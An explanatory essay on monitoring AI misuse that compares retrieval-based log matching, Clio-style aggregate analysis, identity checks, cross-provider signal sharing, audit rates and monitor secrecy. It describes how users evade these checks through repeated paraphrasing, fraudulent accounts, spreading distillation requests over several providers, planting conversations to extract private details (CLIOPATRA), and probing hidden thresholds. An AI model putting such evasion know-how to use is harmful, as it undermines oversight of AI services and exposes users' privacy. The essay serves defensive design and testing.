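An AI company that bans someone can't see what that person does next on their own computer. Police and security firms may find out later which model the person used, for example by seizing the computer or analysing malware. If they recorded the model in every case, along with any earlier bans by AI companies, researchers could begin to estimate how often people switch to a downloadable model after a ban, though only among those who were caught.

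## Which monitoring designs hold up when users adapt?

A provider can do little about a model that runs on someone else's computer, but it can choose how it checks its own service. Schools, journals and platforms have similar choices to make. Four questions help to predict whether a check will still work after people adapt to it:

- Does it work when people know it exists?
- Does evading it cost more than complying?
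- Does it measure something the evader has to keep?
- How many innocent people does it flag, and how much privacy do they lose?

A check for the word "delve" fails the third test because a student loses nothing by deleting the word. A check for malicious links does better on it because a spammer needs the link.

### Matching suspect text against a provider's logs

A provider could store everything its AI writes and search that log when someone submits a suspect text. Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, proposed this as a way to catch reworded text. In one version, software compares embeddings, the lists of numbers that stateful monitors also use. If *y*′ is the embedding of the suspect text and *y*ᵢ that of one text in the log, their similarity is

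(*y*′ · *y*ᵢ) / (|*y*′| |*y*ᵢ|).

An identical text scores 1. The provider flags the suspect text if its highest similarity to anything in the log is above a threshold.

Krishna and colleagues also tried a standard search method that compares words, and it worked better, perhaps because names and technical terms tend to survive rewording. They used it to check paraphrased passages against two logs of 15 million AI texts each, with the threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of human texts. It caught 97% of the paraphrases with the log based on books and 80% with the one based on Wikipedia. In a smaller test, heavy paraphrasing cut the share of AI texts that a watermark detector caught to 56%, while log matching still caught 98%.

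However, the paraphrasing tool was not designed to evade log searches. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) mentions a test in which five rounds of paraphrasing cut the accuracy of log searches by 75%. Repeated paraphrasing may also change the text's meaning, which is a problem for a student who needs a correct essay.

The method works poorly on short texts. Given only 20 words, it found fewer than a quarter of the paraphrases. Detection also gets harder as the log grows, because a larger log is more likely to contain something close to what a person wrote. When the Wikipedia log grew from one million texts to 15 million, recall fell from 90% to 80%. A popular chatbot could generate that many texts within days.

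A log covers only one company's models, and only for as long as the company keeps the text. If the company deletes conversations after 30 days, it can't match them to an essay that a student hands in two months after generating it.

Keeping the text longer would make matching more useful but expose more of what people write. Krishna and colleagues warn that even a search tool that answers only "yes" or "no" could reveal private information. An employer who suspected someone was about to quit could submit a guess at her resignation letter and see whether it matched. A provider could reduce this risk by searching only when a court asks.

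### Looking for patterns across many conversations

Anthropic built its analysis tool Clio, which it now calls Anthropic Insights, to study how people use Claude without having staff read their conversations. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) explain that a model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details. The software groups similar summaries, discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, and has a model describe the rest. Another model then removes any description that still contains private information.

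Grouping similar requests across accounts can expose abuse that no single conversation reveals. Clio found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Each request was allowed, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together and banned them. Clio groups requests by meaning, so changing the wording didn't hide the network. To avoid being grouped, the operators would have had to ask for something other than the keywords they wanted.

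The method is also cheap. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, or a twentieth of a cent each.

Clio can't reliably find one person making one very dangerous request, because it looks for patterns across many conversations. Tamkin and colleagues also warn that it can't prove a kind of misuse is absent. Anthropic did not automatically ban anyone based on the groups of conversations Clio found.

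When Anthropic uses Clio to look for misuse, it turns off some of the privacy protections. It keeps small groups of conversations, skips the final privacy check and can trace results back to accounts, although only a few authorised staff can see these results.

Even with its privacy protections, Clio may leak users' private details. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested an attack on a local copy of Clio that contained invented medical conversations mixed with real chats on other subjects. The attacker planted conversations designed to be grouped with the target's and to make the summary repeat private details. An attacker who knew the target's age, gender and one symptom could recover their medical history in up to 65% of cases, and was almost never wrong when confident. The attack succeeded less often when Clio analysed more conversations.

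Anthropic acknowledged the general risk but questioned how feasible the attack would be. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside research groups used the tool to study Claude conversations. Imperial College London audited the data's privacy. According to Annamalai and colleagues, the auditors could not identify any users, but they did not consider an outside researcher who plants conversations and then reads the results.

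Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, offer a mathematical guarantee instead. Their system adds random noise when it groups conversations and counts keywords, and writes its summaries from the keywords alone. It satisfies differential privacy, which limits how much one conversation can affect the result. For any possible result *E*,

P(*E* with the conversation) ≤ *e*^ε · P(*E* without it) + δ.

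The privacy settings ε and δ are small numbers. If ε is 1 and δ is practically zero, a result that has a 1% chance when a woman's conversation is left out has at most a 2.7% chance when it is included. An outsider who reads the summaries can therefore learn very little about her.

The guarantee protects an attacker's conversation in the same way, so a monitor that relied only on these summaries could hardly detect a lone attacker. It could still detect hundreds of accounts with the same purpose, because the guarantee applies to each conversation separately. This also makes the guarantee weaker for someone who has many conversations about the same illness.

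### Identity checks and tiered access

A monitor often can't distinguish an attacker's request from a professional's. AI companies increasingly ask for proof of identity before they give users access to model capabilities that both groups want.

In April 2026, Anthropic gave only about 40 organisations access to Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at exploiting security flaws to release widely. OpenAI offered its cyber tools more widely but required stronger verification for the riskier ones, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Anthropic now has tiers too, described in *Cyber Verification Program*.

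| Tier | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations that carry out authorised attacks to test security | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Organisations that test critical systems such as power grids | Up to 25 | None |

Individuals must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic normally requires members to let it keep their data, so it can also monitor how they use the extra access. OpenAI's programme also includes a government ID check, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

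These checks make a ban harder to evade, because a second passport is much harder to get than a new email address. Professionals also have a reputation to lose, and an AI company can cut off an entire organisation that breaks the rules.

The main weakness is that identity checks verify the account holder, who may not be the person using the account. Anthropic describes a criminal who used a stolen API key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Defense Access members must now replace their keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December they won't be able to use long-lived keys. OpenAI requires individual members to have a physical security key, which a thief can't copy over the internet.

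People may also go elsewhere. Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, studied age-verification laws for pornography websites in 25 US states, using browsing records from a panel of about 550,000 internet users. Sites that ignored the laws accounted for half of the time people had spent on the top sites. The table shows what happened to the other half.

| Response | Hours, out of every 100 before the restrictions | Share of the affected time |
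|---|---|---|
| Used a VPN to reach the same sites (evasion) | 30 | 60% |
| Moved to sites that ignored the law (displacement) | 10 | 20% |
| Stopped spending the time on adult sites (deterrence) | 10 | 20% |

This study is rare because it measures evasion, displacement and deterrence in the same population. But Pornhub, the largest site, blocked users in nearly all of these states instead of checking their ages, so the study doesn't show how many people would refuse to hand over an ID. The block depended on location, so people could get round it with a VPN. A VPN wouldn't help against an AI company that asked for ID everywhere, but people could still switch to a downloadable model.

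Some of the burden falls on honest users. OpenAI's programme excludes some regions and anyone under 18. After fixing a fault in its verification process, OpenAI removed affected members' access and told them to reapply, with no guarantee of approval. Anthropic warns that its safeguards may still block permitted work by approved users.

ID checks also create sensitive records. In *Identity verification on Claude*, Anthropic says that another company, Persona, holds the IDs and selfies, and that Anthropic can view them when needed, for instance to review an appeal. This keeps the images off Anthropic's systems, but users have to trust two companies.

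### Sharing signals between companies

A banned user can move to another provider, and a large operation can use several at once. Providers can respond by telling each other about suspicious accounts, payment details or patterns of requests.

The case for coordinating across providers is strongest for distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, and called for coordinated action across the industry. In a US government advisory that September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) warned that Chinese companies engaged in distillation spread their requests over several providers to avoid detection at any one, and that their software automatically switches to another route when one is blocked.

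Later that month, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning that began in early July. Anthropic says Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek were all copying Claude that month. The two companies could compare their records to check whether any proxy service carried both sets of requests.

Shared signals go out of date. Anthropic argues that fixed detection rules alone no longer do much to slow groups like the Russian spies whose AI agents kept rewriting their malware. Signals based on patterns of behaviour may last longer, because an operator who wants 15 headlines a day still has to ask the model for them.

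Sharing details of banned accounts between companies can also spread mistakes. Anthropic overturned its bans on 42,000 accounts. If it had shared their details and other companies had banned them automatically, each person might have had to appeal several times, perhaps without knowing where the accusation came from. It is safer for a company that receives a tip to investigate it and ban only on its own evidence.

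### Proof of origin and proof of work

Most checks try to identify AI content, which gives users who want to hide it a reason to evade them. A signed record from a camera can instead show that a photograph is real. The photographer wants to keep that record, and anyone passing off a fake as a photograph would have to forge one.

Camera records help only with pictures that have them. Suppose 30% of the flood pictures in a feed are AI-made. Suppose also that 5% of the real pictures have a valid camera record and none of the fakes do. A picture with a valid record is then real, but one without a record still has a 31% chance of being AI-made. If viewers came to distrust every picture without a record, they would reject 95% of the real ones.

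A valid signature also doesn't prove that a photo's caption is accurate, since a camera will sign a photo of a staged scene or of a screen. And a record that identifies the camera could endanger a witness to a crime.

For written work, the closest equivalent is evidence of how someone produced it, such as the version histories that NeurIPS asked for or Pangram's check for pasted text. This evidence is weaker than a signature because a person can invent drafts or copy out AI text by hand, but it still makes cheating slower.

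In an oral examination, a teacher asks the student about her essay. The student can change every word Claude wrote, but she still has to explain the argument. To pass, she would have to learn the material, which is much of what the university wanted from the assignment.

Jagadeesan and colleagues cite research on the difference between "gaming" a test and improving in a way that also passes it. ICLR's penalty for made-up references has the same advantage.

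Giving each of 300 students a ten-minute oral examination takes 50 hours, while examining a random tenth of them takes five. An examiner may also mistake nerves, poor spoken English or a disability for ignorance. A student who uses AI for the whole essay and then studies it carefully will pass, so an oral examination is a better test of learning than of AI use.

### How the designs compare

| Design | Does it work when people know about it? | What an evader has to change | Main cost to innocent people |
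|---|---|---|---|
| Log matching | Partly; repeated rewording weakens it | Much of the content, or the provider | The provider stores what its AI wrote for them |
| Aggregate analysis | Yes for large networks, no for a lone user | The accounts' shared purpose | Summaries may leak private details |
| Identity checks | Mostly, at companies that use them | Their identity, or the provider | They hand over ID and may lose access by mistake |
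| Shared signals | Until the signals go out of date | Every detail that links the accounts | One company's mistake can spread |
| Signed photographs | Yes, for pictures with a record | They have to forge a signature | Real pictures without a record may look suspicious |
| Drafts and version histories | Partly | They have to invent a history | People without saved drafts can't clear themselves |
| Oral examination | Yes, as a test of understanding | They have to learn the material | It takes time and may penalise nervous students |
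| Text watermark | Yes for intact text, rarely after a paraphrase | The wording, or the provider | Permitted AI editing can leave a mark |
| Hidden instructions | Only against people who don't look for them | A few phrases | Reviewers may blame the authors |
| Stateful monitor | Better than a monitor without memory, but weak if nothing links the accounts | The links between accounts | Software compares their conversations with strangers' |

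None of these designs passes all four tests. Oral examination comes closest for schools, but it has no obvious equivalent for a chatbot with millions of users. An AI company can get some of the same benefit by checking purpose or identity, which are harder to change than wording.

### When a second check adds little

Companies often combine several checks so that one can catch what another misses. This helps less when the same change in users' behaviour defeats several of them.

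Suppose a university uses two checks that each miss 30% of AI-written essays. If *c* is the share of the essays missed by the first check that the second also misses, both miss

0.3 × *c*.

If two checks each miss 30% of essays and their misses are independent, only 9% of the essays get past both. If the same rewriting defeats both checks, nearly 30% do. If the second check misses 80% of the essays that got past the first, 24% get past both, so the second check catches only six more essays in every 100.

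The second check also adds false positives. If each check wrongly flags 1% of human essays and their mistakes are independent, about 2% of honest students get at least one flag. The university would roughly double its false accusations while catching only slightly more AI-written essays.

A watermark and an AI-text detector work poorly together because a thorough paraphrase may defeat both. An oral examination is a better complement to a watermark, since the two should fail in different cases. Before buying a second check, a university should test it on AI-written essays that the first one missed, because the second check's overall recall is a poor guide to how many of those it will catch.

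### How often to audit

If thorough checks are expensive, an institution can audit a random share of cases. Suppose that breaking a rule is worth 10 to a user, that the penalty is 200, and that the user keeps the benefit even if caught. If the institution audits a share *a* of cases and each audit has a recall of *r*, it deters the user when

200 × *a* × *r* > 10.

If audits have a recall of 50%, the operator has to audit more than 10% of cases. If users adapt and recall falls to 10%, the operator has to audit more than 50%. At a recall of 5% or less, even auditing every case isn't enough.

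This assumes that disguise takes no time or effort. If the time and effort reduce the user's gain from breaking the rule by 3, from 10 to 7, the institution can deter the user by auditing more than 35% of cases. If they reduce it by 10 or more, disguise is never worthwhile, so auditing slightly more than 10% is enough again. Making evasion more laborious can therefore be as useful as improving the detector.

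An institution could also keep auditing 10% of cases and raise the penalty above 1,000, but this is no better for innocent people than more audits. If 1% of audits of innocent people end in a false accusation, their average loss is 0.2 with the original penalty and 10% of cases audited. It rises to 1 if the institution either audits 50% of cases or raises the penalty to 1,000. With the higher penalty, fewer innocent people are falsely accused, but each of them loses much more.

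The calculation also assumes that people know the risk and respond to it sensibly. ICML's reviewers risked having their own papers rejected, and hundreds still pasted AI text into their reviews.

### Should a check be secret?

Secrecy delays users from learning to evade a monitor. If they can test it freely and always see the result immediately, each test can halve the range of possible values for a hidden threshold, so seven tests are enough to find one value among 100. A company can slow this search by limiting attempts, or by delaying bans and then banning many accounts at once.

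People need to know why they were flagged to challenge the decision. OpenAI says its support staff can't override a failed verification or give details of the checks behind it. This makes it harder for an impostor to learn what went wrong, but a security researcher with a genuine passport may not find out either. Delayed bans cause a similar problem, because an innocent user learns of the suspicion only when the account closes. Secrecy can also hide a company's mistakes from outsiders who might have noticed a pattern.

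A check can work even when parts of it are public. Anthropic has explained how its watermark works but keeps the key secret. A university can announce that it will question a random tenth of its students about their essays without saying which students. Knowing the rule doesn't help anyone avoid selection. Everyone faces the same risk, though some students will complain that others did the same thing and weren't checked.

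Keeping a monitoring rule secret is harder to justify than keeping a key secret, because a company can replace a leaked key and the design still works. A check that flags texts with three stock phrases, for example, loses most of its value once people learn the rule, and until then honest writers can't tell what to avoid.

Some information about evasion should probably stay private. In its pilot with outside researchers, Anthropic shared most of the misuse they found but altered or removed categories that described how users got around its safeguards. It did this to fewer than 5% of the categories in each study and told the researchers which ones and why. The public could still learn what people had tried to do without getting instructions for it.

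An independent reviewer could similarly handle appeals, with access to the full evidence and the hidden rule. The user would be told which rule and which conversation were at issue. This costs money and requires users to trust the reviewer, but it is much better than appealing to the same staff who made the decision.

### How to test a monitor honestly

Testing a monitor on people who don't know about it shows how well it works before users adapt. In an adaptive test, like the two-month one by Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, people who know about the monitor try to beat it. A monitor that holds up should do at least as well against people who are equally skilled but know less about it.

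A company should also remeasure recall after users learn about the monitor. Suppose it plants 200 test violations before announcing the monitor and catches 180, then plants 200 more six months later and catches 120. Recall has fallen from 90% to 60%, far more than chance would explain. The second set has to include the evasion methods users have adopted since the announcement, because repeating the original 200 would probably give 90% again.

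False positive rates need to be calculated separately for each group of users. If a detector wrongly flags 5.5% of 1,000 students who write in a second language and 0.5% of 9,000 others, it wrongly flags 55 students in the first group and 45 in the second. The overall rate is only 1%, but the second-language writers are a tenth of the students and more than half of those wrongly flagged.

Small groups also need enough test cases, because a clean result on 100 innocent people still allows a false positive rate of about 3%.

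In 2024, Tamkin and colleagues used Anthropic's Clio to compare the flags from its safety classifiers with another model's ratings of how worrying each conversation was. The classifiers wrongly flagged several groups of harmless conversations, including requests for help with CVs and questions about Dungeons & Dragons monsters, and often missed translations of sexually explicit text. The study compared conversations by subject, so it doesn't show whether some kinds of people get flagged more often. The other model may also have made mistakes.

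In 2026, providers published less about how well their monitors work. Imperial College London's audit tested whether Anthropic's research data exposed users, not whether the company's monitors caught misuse. Anthropic says it is trying to reduce false positives for approved cybersecurity work but doesn't say how many there are. OpenAI admitted its verification fault but didn't say how many people lost access. No provider seems to have published all three of these figures for a monitor: its recall against informed testers, its recall some months after disclosure, and its false positive rate for each group of users.
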